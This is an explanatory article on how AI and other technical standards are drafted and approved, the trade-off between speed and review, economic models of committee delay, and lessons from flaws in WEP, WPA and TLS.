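# Speed and rigor in writing technical standards for AI

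## How technical standards are written and where the time goes

A technical standard is a published document that sets agreed requirements or methods for a product, process or service. For example, one standard gives the dimensions of a screw thread, and another describes the messages two computers exchange to open an encrypted connection. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

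Standards matter for artificial intelligence because legislators have begun to rely on them. The European Union's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as accuracy and human oversight, and leaves much of the practical detail to standards. Those standards are late, and companies and regulators are waiting for them. The organisations that write them could work faster, but most ways of speeding up the process remove or shorten a check on the text.

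These organisations differ mainly in who takes part. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, as members. Their joint subcommittee SC 42 writes international AI standards. CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts, each have 34 national members and set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. Engineers and companies take part more directly in the IEEE, an engineers' association whose standards include Wi-Fi; SAE International, which covers vehicles; and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's protocols. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency, not a consensus body. Its own staff write its documents, and it invites public comment but has no members who vote on the result.

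### An international standard, stage by stage

A national body that wants an international standard, for example on testing AI systems, first submits a proposal under the joint ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026). The committee's participating members, or P-members (the countries that have signed up for active work), vote on it for 12 weeks, or for eight if the chair shortens the ballot. Two-thirds of those voting must approve the proposal, and four or five countries, depending on the size of the committee, must nominate experts to work on it.

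A working group of those experts then writes a working draft. This stage lasts as long as the group needs to agree. The committee stage follows and is the main check on technical content. National bodies have eight weeks to comment on the draft, which the chair can extend to 16, and the committee must respond to every comment. If disagreements remain, the committee circulates a new draft.

The committee stage ends when the chair finds consensus, meaning general agreement with no sustained opposition from an important party. Consensus does not require unanimity. The chair decides whether an objection counts as sustained opposition and must try in good faith to resolve it, but the Directives describe such opposition as "not akin to a right to veto".

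The draft now goes to an enquiry, in which all national bodies, including those that took no part in the drafting, have 12 weeks to vote and comment. If it passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, members usually vote again on a final draft, this time for six weeks. They can accept or reject that text but can no longer change its technical content. Publication follows within six weeks.

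The enquiry and the final vote use the same double threshold. At least two-thirds of the P-members' votes must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. Each country has one vote, and objections without technical reasons and abstentions do not count. ISO requires P-members to vote and allows other full members to do so. The quarter rule is often harder to satisfy. If 30 P-members vote and nine object, 70 per cent are in favour, but 30 per cent are against and the draft fails. If ten other countries also vote, all in favour, only nine of 40 votes, or 22.5 per cent, are against and the same draft passes.

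At their default lengths, the proposal ballot, the committee consultation and the two later votes add up to 38 weeks. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) gives 24 to 36 months as the typical time for an ISO/IEC standard and 18 to 48 months for an IEEE one. So most of the time passes between these steps. The Directives allow up to 44 weeks of that time for preparing the enquiry draft, finalising the text after the vote and circulating the final draft. The rest goes into drafting and answering comments.

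ISO and IEC also automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, unless they grant a single extension of up to a year. Time that laboratories spend testing a method and comparing results does not count towards the limit, so a committee does not have to give up this testing to meet its deadline.

### A European standard written for a law

The EU's regulation on standardisation, Regulation 1025/2012 (European Union, 2024), defines a harmonised standard as a European standard that a European standards organisation adopts at the European Commission's request to help apply EU harmonisation law. For the AI Act, the Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, cybersecurity and dataset quality. JTC 21 has responded to the request on datasets with a draft, EN 18284, and the steps it goes through show how the European procedure differs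 from the international one.

The procedure begins with the Commission's request, which specifies the legal requirements that the standard should cover. CEN and CENELEC then vote on whether to accept the request. Once a project starts, a "standstill" bars national members from publishing new national standards that conflict with the European work, so a slow European project can also delay national alternatives.

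JTC 21's experts then draft the text. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft, and outside consultants assess the drafts against the law. EN 18284 went through the Commission's assessment before CEN-CENELEC sent it to Enquiry, when national members collect public comments and vote, in November 2025. Under the rules of CEN-CENELEC (2026), the Enquiry lasts 12 weeks, and the committee must decide how to handle each comment. The Formal Vote on the final text took eight weeks under the January 2026 edition of those rules. After approval, national bodies normally have six months to adopt the text as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it.

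CEN and CENELEC weight these votes by country size. In CEN, at least 55 per cent of the votes cast must be in favour, and they must come from countries with at least 65 per cent of the population of all those voting. CENELEC uses fixed weights, from 29 for Germany or France down to three for Malta, and requires both a simple majority of members and 71 per cent of the weighted votes.

Under CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, both organisations count the votes twice when the Commission has requested the standard, once for all members and once for "Blue-type" members, those from the European Economic Area (EEA). If the counts disagree, the EEA count decides. Türkiye, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia hold about 27 per cent of the population weight in CEN, but on these standards they can neither get a draft adopted nor block one. Among the EEA members, the population rule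 gives large countries considerable power. If all 29 vote, Germany, France and the Netherlands can together block a draft because they have about 37 per cent of the EEA members' population.

A published harmonised standard gains special legal effect only after the Commission has checked it against the law and cited it in the *Official Journal of the European Union*. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that a product following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show that it does not. An annex to the standard lists the clauses that address each legal requirement. Companies may comply in another way, but they must then show that their product meets the requirements.

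This legal effect is one reason for the number of checks. The EU's Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025), the procedures introduced in response were necessary but made the whole process more burdensome.

### Where six years go

In 2024 a harmonised standard took 6.1 years on average from request to citation. CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*, a 2026 position paper, divides that time into three phases:

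| Phase | Who is responsible | Average time, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and adopting the request | Commission | 1.7 years |
| Drafting, including the Enquiry and votes | CEN and CENELEC, with the Commission's consultants | 3.1 years for texts of European origin; 4.4 years for texts based on ISO/IEC work |
| Submission and citation | CEN and CENELEC (0.3 years), then the Commission (0.9 years) | 1.2 years |

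The phases add up to 6.0 years with the shorter drafting time and 7.3 with the longer one, rather than the 6.1-year total. This is probably because the total comes from the Commission's evaluation and the drafting times from CEN and CENELEC's own records. The Commission's rounded figures are six years in all and three for drafting. Some of the waiting has since become shorter. Citation took 0.7 years in 2026, and CEN and CENELEC now offer standards for citation as soon as they publish them instead of in quarterly batches.

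The position paper also compares harmonised standards with ordinary European standards, which have no link to a Commission request. Drafting an ordinary standard took 2.6 years if the text originated in Europe and 2.7 years if it came from ISO or IEC. CEN and CENELEC conclude that harmonised standards take longer mainly because of the extra procedures. They have an interest in that conclusion, since they wrote the paper to answer politicians who had blamed standardisation for taking eight years.

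The figures support part of this claim. Both kinds of standard go through the same basic stages, so something connected with harmonisation does seem to lengthen drafting, by about half a year for European texts and 1.8 years for international ones. But the comparison does not show that the Commission's assessment is the cause. Harmonised standards support product law, where the parties probably have more to lose from an unfavourable clause, and nobody has matched the two groups by subject. *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe's standardisation system* (2024), a paper from the digital industry association DIGITALEUROPE, offers another explanation, which is that the Commission has required European changes to international standards and these take time. That would fit the gap being widest for texts that came from ISO or IEC. The Commission names recurrent quality problems in the drafts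 as a root cause, in which case some of the added months went into fixing them.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the extra time made the standards better. Even without the Commission, drafting takes 2.6 years, of which the Enquiry (12 weeks) and the Formal Vote (eight weeks) account for less than five months.

### Ways to go faster, and what each one weakens

Rigor means the checks a draft must pass before publication: expert review, testing, public comment, votes and independent assessment. An acceleration is any measure that shortens the time to publication. Some, such as ending the quarterly batches, only remove waiting time, but the six that follow also weaken a check.

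The most direct way to save time is to skip a vote. An ISO/IEC chair may leave out the committee stage, although the Directives advise against it where consensus or quality could suffer. In Europe, skipping the second vote will become normal. CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* provides that from the first quarter of 2027 a draft that passes its Enquiry will go straight to publication, unless the committee has made technical changes. If the committee sends no instructions within six weeks, the central office will publish anyway. Members lose their last look at the finished text, but that loss is small if the text has not changed since they voted on it. The greater risk is probably that a committee in a hurry will reject technical comments, or save them for the next revision, to avoid the second vote.

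Running stages in parallel saves time without removing any of them. Under the same reform, working groups may start drafting while members are still voting on whether to take up the project, which makes the vote less effective at screening out projects. The Enquiry may also open with only the English text. Translators get eight weeks, the last four of which fall within the 12-week Enquiry, so readers who depend on the French or German version have about eight weeks to study it. From the last quarter of 2026, the reform also cuts the Formal Vote from eight weeks to four, which halves the time national members have to consult at home.

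A smaller drafting group usually agrees sooner, but it has fewer experts looking for mistakes, and one interested party can dominate it more easily. The Commission's evaluation found that even in committees of ordinary size, small firms and civil society groups often lack the resources to take part effectively.

Adopting an outside text replaces much of the committee's own drafting. The software format SPDX, for example, matured in a community under the Linux Foundation before it became the standard ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021, and ISO and IEC have a fast-track procedure for existing standards. Adoption can weaken the committee's technical review, because national experts first see the text when its users already depend on it and have reason to resist changes. Rajbahadur and colleagues argue that developing a standard in an outside community first has advantages, including faster iteration and validation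 against real practice. But it can still be slow. Their own extension of SPDX to AI models and datasets began in 2021 and was published in April 2024, after about 80 meetings and nearly a year of public consultation. In Europe, harmonised standards based on ISO/IEC work took longer than those written from scratch.

When government staff write the document, members don't have to agree on it. NIST works this way, and in the EU the Commission adopts "common specifications" for health data. Outsiders can comment on such a text but cannot vote it down, so members lose the power to refuse it. The Commission's evaluation suggests that alternative routes may be needed more broadly. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, reported in *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* that the Commission meant to propose a revision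 of the regulation by the end of September 2026.

The last method is to publish a provisional document, which needs fewer approval steps and comes up for review or expires after a set time.

| Provisional document | Approval | Permitted life |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Technical Specification (TS) | Eight-week ballot; two-thirds of P-members voting | First review within five years; no fixed maximum |
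| ISO/IEC Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | Eight-week ballot; simple majority of P-members voting | Six years, then conversion or withdrawal |
| CEN-CENELEC Technical Specification (TS) | 12-week weighted vote of national members | Review at least every three years |
| CEN or CENELEC Workshop Agreement (CWA) | Agreement among the workshop's participants; safety matters excluded | Withdrawal if a later European Standard conflicts with it |

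Neither an ISO/IEC Publicly Available Specification (PAS) nor an ISO/IEC Technical Specification goes through the enquiry among all national bodies, and the committee stage is optional for both. The PAS has the lightest procedure, which ISO and IEC reserve for urgent market needs, but by a fixed date the committee must convert it into another type of document or let it lapse. By contrast, the committee may confirm a Technical Specification any number of times, for up to 12 years at a time, so a document meant to be provisional can become permanent in practice. A committee may publish a Technical Specification because the technology is still developing or because a draft standard failed to win approval. ISO and IEC publish Technical Reports by simple majority too, but these contain only information, not requirements.

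### Quality, capture and adoption

Faster or slower procedures matter for what they do to the result, and three outcomes can be observed from outside.

Quality is the degree to which the text is correct, clear and sufficient for its purpose. It differs from rigor because a draft can pass every check and still contain a serious flaw. Evidence of quality comes after publication, for example when researchers find a security hole in the specified method or the standard is withdrawn early. Corrections are especially useful evidence because ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC reserve them for errors or ambiguities that could lead to incorrect or unsafe use. A lack of reported problems is weaker evidence, since people may not have used the standard enough to find its faults.

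A standard is captured when its content is controlled by a party whose interests differ from those the standard is meant to serve. One sign is a clause that benefits one participant and survives well-founded technical objections without a technical answer. Committee records can help identify such clauses, because ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC committees must deal with the comments they receive and record sustained opposition. A committee full of company employees does not by itself show capture, since companies often have the most expertise.

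Adoption is the use of a standard by the organisations it is meant for, whether by choice, by contract or by law. Signs of adoption are products built to the standard, certificates, purchasing contracts that name it, and laws that refer to it. European national bodies must turn an EN into a national standard whether or not any company uses it, so that formal step is not evidence of adoption in this sense.

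## Why committees are slow and what delay can buy

Most of the time it takes to produce a standard goes to drafting and reaching agreement. Economists have studied why agreement takes so long, mainly for compatibility standards, which let products from different makers work together. In their models, every committee member wants a common standard but prefers its own design.

### Committees and markets

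Suppose two firms have developed rival designs for the same connector. Both earn more if they settle on one design, because customers can then combine their products, but the firm whose design wins earns extra. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, trace this extra gain to products already on the market, a head start in development, and patents that other firms must license. Each firm pushes harder for its own design when the extra gain is larger.

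*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways of settling such a dispute. In a committee, the firms negotiate before either commits to a design. In the market, each firm may commit without consulting the other, and a common standard emerges only if one moves first and the other follows. The paper shows that the committee reaches a common standard more often but later, and that it does better overall even after accounting for the delay. A mixed system, in which the firms negotiate but either may commit at any time, does better still. So an outside event that breaks a deadlock, such as one firm shipping its product, does not necessarily harm the committee's work.

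### Holding out

Farrell and Saloner modelled the committee as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in, at a cost to both. In an example with invented figures, the winner gains 12 million more than the loser, and each month without a standard costs each firm 1 million.

Neither firm can plan to concede on a date its rival can predict, because the rival would simply wait for that date. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both firms follow the same strategy and neither can do better by changing its own, each concedes at random at a constant rate that leaves the other indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. Waiting another month costs a firm 1 million, and it gains 12 million if its rival concedes, so each firm must concede at a rate of 1/12 a month. Since either firm can end the dispute, the combined rate is 1/6 a month. The expected delay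 is therefore six months, although about one dispute in seven lasts more than a year.

In general, the expected delay is the stake divided by twice the monthly cost to each side:

| Winner's extra gain | Monthly cost to each side | Rate at which each side concedes | Expected delay | Expected cost to both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 1 million | 1/12 a month | 6 months | 12 million |
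| 24 million | 1 million | 1/24 a month | 12 months | 24 million |
| 12 million | 2 million | 1/6 a month | 3 months | 12 million |

The delay doubles if the stakes double, and halves if each firm loses twice as much per day of waiting. Either way, the firms' combined losses from waiting equal the winner's gain on average, so neither firm can expect to do better than if it had conceded on the first day. Making delay more expensive doesn't reduce the firms' total losses, but it helps everyone else who is waiting for the standard. Tossing a coin at the start would give each firm the same chance of winning without the wait.

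This reasoning suggests that some popular remedies, such as meeting more often, have little effect, because the committee still has to wait for one side to give in. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe 2009; journal version 2012) cites the IEC's annual report for 1994. By then the IEC had cut the time for approval and publication by 60 per cent, but preparation and technical development took about as long as before. Sometimes neither side gives in, as when an IEEE committee on ultra-wideband, a short-range wireless technology, disbanded after three years because two industry factions could not agree.

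The model simplifies real committees in two ways that matter for safety standards. It gives each side a veto, which a single objector in an ISO/IEC committee does not have. It also assumes that both sides prefer either design to no standard, but a firm that would rather have no safety standard loses nothing by waiting and has no reason to concede.

### When delay selects the better design

In the example above, delay is pure waste because it makes no difference which design wins. Farrell and Simcoe dropped this assumption. In their model, each side knows the quality of its own design but not its rival's. Both sides benefit from a better standard, but the winner gets a larger share of the benefit.

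Under these conditions the firm with the better design holds out longer and wins. A better design raises a firm's payoff from winning but not its payoff from conceding, which depends on the rival's design, so a firm with a weak design gives up early. Farrell and Simcoe define the vested interest as the winner's advantage over the loser, as a proportion of the loser's share. As the vested interest shrinks towards zero, so does the delay, but the better design still wins.

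To see how the delay varies with quality, suppose a design's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the winner's share is 20 per cent larger than the loser's, and both firms discount future benefits at 10 per cent a year. By Farrell and Simcoe's formula, a firm whose design has a quality of 0.5 concedes after about seven months, and one whose design has a quality of 0.9 concedes after about 40. If these two designs compete, the better one wins in about seven months. If designs of 0.9 and 0.95 compete, the committee waits about 40 months for a standard that is hardly better than the alternative.

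A deadline can therefore lower quality. If someone who cannot tell which design is better has to choose before the weaker side concedes, the worse design wins half the time. In the illustration, tossing a coin on the first day would reduce the standard's average quality from 0.67 to 0.5. But Farrell and Simcoe show that in many cases the best policy is to let the dispute run for a while and then have a neutral party pick at random. Here the best time to do so is after about 17 months. By then, only designs with a quality above 0.71 remain, and only about 8 per cent of disputes last that long. In those disputes, the random choice lowers quality by 0.05 on average.

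Announcing this deadline in advance does not lead firms with weak designs to hold out for a lucky draw. Any rival still in the contest probably has a much better design, and a firm with a weak design would gain more from the loser's share of that design's value than from winning with its own.

The neutral party might be a government agency that will decide if industry does not, or a committee member with a deciding vote and no design of its own. A deadline after which the project lapses is weaker, because the same parties can start again. The 36-month limit in the ISO/IEC Directives may have this weakness if a committee can propose a cancelled project again.

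Delay does not always select the better design. If the quality of the two designs is closely correlated, for instance because both rest on the same untested method, a firm's willingness to hold out may reveal little about which is better. If the correlation is perfect, it reveals nothing. Firms may also differ in patience for reasons unrelated to quality. Farrell and Simcoe point out that small firms often need a standard more urgently than large ones, so a long dispute may favour the large firm's proposal and make capture more likely.

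Waiting alone also does nothing to correct a design. Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2010) uses a different model, in which firms keep improving their proposals while they bargain, so some delay is worthwhile. Delay becomes excessive when firms both have private stakes in particular designs and lack a cheap way to compensate the loser. Even excessive delay may produce a better standard, because the committee holds out for higher quality, but the compromises needed to satisfy everyone may worsen the design and could erase that gain.

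These models favour speeding up a committee by lowering the stakes over cutting the dispute short. Rules requiring members to license their patents on reasonable terms make winning less valuable, and in Farrell and Simcoe's model that shortens the delay without leading to a worse choice of standard. Starting before firms have products to defend has a similar effect, but the committee then knows less about what users will need. The internet's address format, IPv4, was standardised early in this way, and its 32-bit format allowed too few addresses. A committee can also write both competing designs into the standard, as one did for the modem standard V.42. That ends the argument, but two products can follow the same standard and still fail to work together.

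### Measuring delay at the IETF

In a 2012 study in the *American Economic Review*, Simcoe tested his model on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which keeps public archives of its drafts and emails and later wrote the encryption protocol TLS 1.3. He counted the days from the first version to the last for 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003 and that were revised at least once.

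The IETF endorses its standards-track documents, which specify what developers' products must do. Its informational and experimental documents go through the same review, often in the same working group, but the IETF does not endorse them, so firms have little reason to fight over them. Simcoe used these as a comparison group and found that standards took 774 days on average, while the other documents took 595.

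Standards also took much longer to complete. Those that began as drafts in 1993 took 490 days on average and those from 2001 took 1,002, although the average fell to 703 for 2003. The overall trend was an increase of 49 days a year, or about 16 months over the decade. The other documents slowed by 31 days a year, so much of the slowdown affected documents in which nobody had much at stake. It may have happened because the IETF had far more drafts to handle.

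Simcoe measured commercial interest as the share of organisations on each working group's mailing list that had a company-style address, such as one ending in ".com". He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Each additional percentage point was associated with 7.8 more days of delay for standards, relative to the other documents. The ratio rose by 30 points over the period, so he attributes about eight months of extra delay, roughly half of the trend, to commercialisation.

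The size of the effect depends on the method. Comparing documents within the same working group gives 5.4 days per point, looking at standards alone gives 4.2, and correcting for drafts that change track gives 12.3. Over 30 points, these figures imply a delay of four months to a year. The effect was strongest for applications and data transport, where companies were introducing new products, and close to zero in some other areas. Standards with academic or non-profit authors also had about five months more delay, relative to other documents, than those with only commercial authors. Simcoe attributes this to such authors having less to offer companies in a compromise.

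The study's main strength is its comparison group. A slow chair, a difficult technology or a queue at the review stage should delay both kinds of document, so comparing them removes much of the effect of these causes. But the IETF did not assign documents to the two tracks at random, and authors sometimes moved a controversial draft off the standards track. Simcoe corrected for this by using the wording of the first draft, since words such as "MUST" indicate that the authors intended a standard. The correction made the estimated effect larger, which suggests that these moves did not inflate the main estimate. The delay may also arise because groups that attract many companies write standards that are more important as well as more contested, and members take more care over them. This explanation is harder to exclude.

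The study also can't show whether the extra months were wasted, because Simcoe did not measure the standards' technical quality or how much delay harmed users. In earlier versions of the paper, he found that later documents and patents cited slower standards more often, but found no such pattern for documents that weren't standards. This is consistent with delay improving quality, but important standards might attract both more citations and longer arguments.

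More recent work on the IETF suggests that its process also loses good proposals. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018; journal version 2025) models how teams of authors find out whether a draft is worth continuing. It estimates that 60 per cent of proposals were good enough to publish but that only a third of those survived review. Experienced authors, and those whose drafts received more attention from the IETF community, learned sooner whether to continue. These figures come from a model of the authors' decisions, because nobody can directly observe whether an abandoned draft was good. If they are roughly right, early comments from more reviewers would save time without removing a check.

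### Choosing a friendlier body

A firm that faces a slow or hostile committee may take its design to another one. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses this choice. A demanding body is less likely to approve a design, but its approval does more to convince users. The firm therefore picks the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade people to adopt the design. A firm with an attractive technology can go to a friendly body and offer users few concessions, while a firm with a weak one needs a stricter body, or concessions such as free patent licences, to win users over.

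Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested this theory on the rules of nearly 60 standards bodies. As predicted, bodies that leaned towards technology sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them, and the pattern was clearer in fields where sponsors had many bodies to choose from. The evidence concerns rules on patents, and does not show that sponsor-friendly bodies are faster or that their standards are worse. Forum shopping probably had little effect on Simcoe's results, because the IETF had few competitors for internet standards.

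In this theory, the need to convince users keeps a sponsor from choosing the most accommodating standards body. That restraint is weaker when a law gives a standard legal effect, because companies then have a reason to follow the standard even if they think little of the body that approved it. A harmonised standard has to come from a European standards organisation, but a sponsor can have its text approved elsewhere and then offer it to the European committee as a finished document. A committee short of time has good reason to accept it.

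## Encryption for Wi-Fi and the web: flaws found after and before publication

Unlike the firms in the economists' models, people who design encryption often don't know how good their own design is, because a serious weakness can go unnoticed until a specialist tries to exploit it. It therefore matters whether specialists examine a design before the standards body publishes it. They examined TLS 1.3, which protects web traffic, before publication, but examined WEP, the first encryption method for Wi-Fi, only afterwards.

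### What was wrong with WEP

The IEEE published WEP (Wired Equivalent Privacy) in 1997 as part of 802.11, the standard behind Wi-Fi. Anyone within range can pick up radio traffic or add messages to it. WEP therefore had to keep messages confidential, keep outsiders off the network and stop anyone from altering messages in transit. In 2001 Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner showed in *Intercepting Mobile Communications* that WEP did none of these.

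WEP encrypts each packet by combining it with a keystream, a sequence of random-looking bits that a cipher called RC4 generates from the network's secret key. If two packets use the same keystream, combining them cancels it out, and an attacker who knows the contents of one can then read the other. To prevent this, WEP adds a 24-bit number to the key so that the keystream can change with every packet, but the standard didn't require the number to change. Even when it does change, 24 bits allow only about 16.8 million values, and a busy access point uses them all in less than half a day. Equipment that picks the number at random will probably repeat one after about 5,000 packets, which takes a few minutes.

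WEP used the CRC-32 checksum to detect tampering, although engineers had designed it to catch accidental errors. Anyone can calculate it without the key, and it changes predictably when the message changes. An attacker can therefore alter an encrypted packet and correct the checksum without decrypting anything. One attack in the paper changes a packet's destination address, so that the access point decrypts the packet and forwards it to the attacker's computer.

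These weaknesses were in the standard itself, so even products that followed it exactly had them. US export controls had limited the standard's key to 40 bits. Several manufacturers offered a 104-bit key instead, but the longer key did not stop these attacks.

In August 2001, *Weaknesses in the Key Scheduling Algorithm of RC4* (Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir, 2001) described a worse problem. For a large class of keys, a small part of the key determines much of the cipher's early output. The paper concluded that the way WEP used RC4 was "completely insecure". An eavesdropper who collected several million packets could work out the key itself. Within a week another team had done this on a real network, and others soon released free tools that automated the attack.

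Borisov and colleagues blamed the flaws on a lack of cryptographic expertise and outside review. Specialists already knew that a CRC does not protect against deliberate tampering, and the designers could have learned from IPsec, an earlier protocol for encrypting internet traffic. Outside cryptographers would almost certainly have caught many of the flaws, but nobody had invited them to review the standard. The IEEE did not keep it secret, but researchers had to pay hundreds of dollars for a copy.

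### An interim repair from an unfinished draft

An IEEE task group was already working on a replacement, an amendment called 802.11i. According to the IEEE's log (2004), the group's first draft won 52 per cent approval in a May 2001 ballot, short of the 75 per cent it needed, and drew more than 1,000 comments. In an informal poll that August, members agreed unanimously that a secure fix for existing hardware should come out before they finished the amendment.

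A second ballot failed in May 2002, with 90 votes for and 112 against. More comments concerned how to use AES, the stronger cipher that was to replace RC4, than any other topic. The draft specified a method called OCB, on which IBM held patent claims. Supporters of a rival method, which its designers had chosen partly to avoid patents, lost votes in January and March 2002 but won in July by 67 to 1. As in the economists' models, a private stake in one design may have prolonged the dispute. The delay led to a method that manufacturers could use without a patent licence, which probably helped adoption.

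The Wi-Fi Alliance, a trade association that certifies wireless products, decided not to wait for this process to end. Its chairman, Dennis Eaton, expected the full standard in about a year, which he called "a little too long" in InternetNews' *WPA*. In late 2002 the Alliance announced Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA), which consisted of the parts of the 802.11i draft that were ready and would run on existing equipment. WPA left out AES, which needed new hardware, and unfinished features such as fast switching between access points.

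WPA kept the RC4 hardware but mixed a new key for each packet, lengthened the 24-bit initialization vector to 48 bits and added a keyed code to detect tampering. Old chips were too slow for a strong code, so the designers chose a weak one and limited how often an attacker could guess. Equipment that detects a forgery must change its keys, and it may do so only once a minute.

The Wi-Fi Alliance (2003) certified the first WPA products in April 2003, and The Register reported that WPA would become mandatory for certification from August. Meanwhile, 802.11i went through seven more drafts and missed its expected date of September 2003. The IEEE ratified it on 24 June 2004 (Hachman, *Wi-Fi Security Spec Ratified*, 2004). In September, the Wi-Fi Alliance (2004) certified the first products built to the full standard, under the name WPA2.

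WPA thus gave buyers usable protection 16 months earlier. According to Wi-Fi Networking News' *Caring about 802.11i* (2004), it had "succeeded wildly", though this was a trade site's impression, not a count of networks. The Alliance skipped the remaining votes, but the main components had already been through the task group, which adopted the tamper-protection code in January 2002. The Alliance also avoided the most contested subject by leaving AES for later.

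### How long WEP survived

The Alliance required WPA only in new products and let manufacturers decide whether to update older ones. Many shops kept their old equipment and continued to use WEP.

TJX, an American retail group, became the best-known example. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Report of an Investigation into the Security, Collection and Retention of Personal Information* (2007) estimated that a break-in to the company's network affected 45 million payment cards. TJX suspected that the intruders had entered in July 2005 through WEP-protected access points at two Marshalls stores in Miami. According to Datamation's *WLAN Security Blamed for TJX Payment Card Breach*, investigators did not conclusively prove this, and other failings contributed. They found that TJX had taken too long to replace WEP. The company decided to replace it in September 2005 and finished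 in January 2007, the month it disclosed the breach, eWeek reported.

By the summer of 2005, certified products using WPA, a better specification, had been on sale for two years, but TJX had not adopted it. The card industry eventually forced the change through new rules from the PCI Security Standards Council (2008), which sets security requirements for businesses that take cards. The rules barred new WEP systems after March 2009 and phased out existing ones by June 2010. Wi-Fi Networking News attributed WEP's long survival among retailers to ageing point-of-sale equipment. According to American Banker's *Wireless Networks When Merchants Bleed Data*, some shops that had installed WPA still kept a WEP connection open for one or two old devices, which could undo much of the benefit of the upgrade.

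### Flaws in WPA2 and WPA3

WEP's successors all had flaws too, and the time between release and discovery varied widely:

| Specification | Introduced | Notable attack published | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEP | 1997 | 2001 | Read and alter traffic, then recover the key |
| WPA | 2003 | 2008 | Decrypt short packets and forge a few |
| WPA2 | 2004 | 2017 | Replay packets and decrypt some traffic |
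| WPA3 | 2018 | 2019 | Gather clues that help to guess the password |

Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven in Belgium discovered the WPA2 attack. While a device and an access point exchanged messages to agree on a new key, an attacker could repeat one message and make the device install the same key twice. The device then restarted its packet counter and used the same keystream again. WEP had failed for the same reason. Cryptographers had published a correct proof in 2005 that the key exchange was secure, but the proof did not cover the moment when a device installs the key. The flaw had gone unnoticed through three years of drafting and balloting and 13 years of use.

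WPA3 relies on a newer exchange that protects weak passwords better. The IEEE had adopted it for another type of wireless network in 2011, seven years before the Alliance launched WPA3. Within a year of the launch, Vanhoef and Eyal Ronen still found that the time some devices took to do the calculations revealed information about the password. They argued that the Alliance could have avoided the problem by preparing WPA3 more openly.

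### Patching TLS after publication

TLS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Netscape released its predecessor, SSL, in 1995. The IETF then took over the protocol, renamed it and published versions 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 between 1999 and 2008. In *Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS* (2016), Paterson and van der Merwe described the IETF's process for these versions as "design, release, break, patch" and contrasted it with the approach to TLS 1.3. Van der Merwe updated this account in *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (2018), as TLS 1.3 neared completion.

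Patches to the older versions often failed. In one early attack, the attacker sent altered messages to a server and observed its responses. TLS 1.1 included a countermeasure that left a small difference in the server's timing. The designers of TLS 1.1 knew about the difference but thought nobody could exploit it. In 2013 two researchers did, and OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of TLS, needed about 500 lines of new code to remove it. In 2009 researchers found a way to make a server treat an attacker's data as coming from an honest user. The IETF patched this flaw, but in 2014 another team revived the attack by combining features that nobody had analysed together.

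TLS also used RC4, the cipher in WEP. Cryptographers had been finding weaknesses in RC4 for about 15 years when the IETF banned it from TLS in March 2015. In the SSL Pulse survey a month earlier, about three-quarters of some 150,000 popular sites still accepted it. Van der Merwe concluded that the TLS community tended to wait for a working attack before it acted, and that it sometimes kept weaker methods so that new software could still communicate with old software.

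### Analysing TLS 1.3 before publication

When the IETF began drafting TLS 1.3 in April 2014, it asked researchers to look for flaws before it published the standard. The working group removed RC4 and other weak features and separated two parts of the protocol whose interaction had made earlier versions hard to analyse. Researchers and engineers compared results at workshops in 2016 and 2017.

One of these analyses found a serious flaw before it reached a draft. Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, including van der Merwe, modeled draft 10 in Tamarin, a program that searches the possible runs of a protocol for one that breaks a stated security goal. Draft 10 met its goals. The team then added a feature that the working group was planning, which lets a server ask a user's device to prove its identity after the connection has begun. They found that an attacker positioned between the device and the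 server could pass on the proof that the device had made for one server and use it to impersonate the device to another. The working group included a fix in draft 11, the first to contain the feature.

Another team analysed draft 10 at about the same time and did not find this problem, presumably because the feature was not yet in the text. As with the WPA2 proof, an analysis covers only what its model includes. Another mode lets a returning user send data immediately, and researchers described how an attacker could resend that data. The group kept the mode for its speed and added warnings.

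The IETF published the standard in August 2018, after 28 revisions of the first draft. Getting from the first draft to the last took nearly four years, almost twice the average that Simcoe measured for IETF standards between 1993 and 2003.

Some existing firewalls and similar devices cut off connections that did not look like TLS 1.2. When browser makers tried TLS 1.3 on live traffic in 2017, so many connections failed that they postponed its general release. The working group spent much of the year on the problem, and in draft 22, that November, it made the opening messages look like those of a resumed TLS 1.2 connection. Mathematical analysis could not have revealed the problem, which depended on how other companies had built their products.

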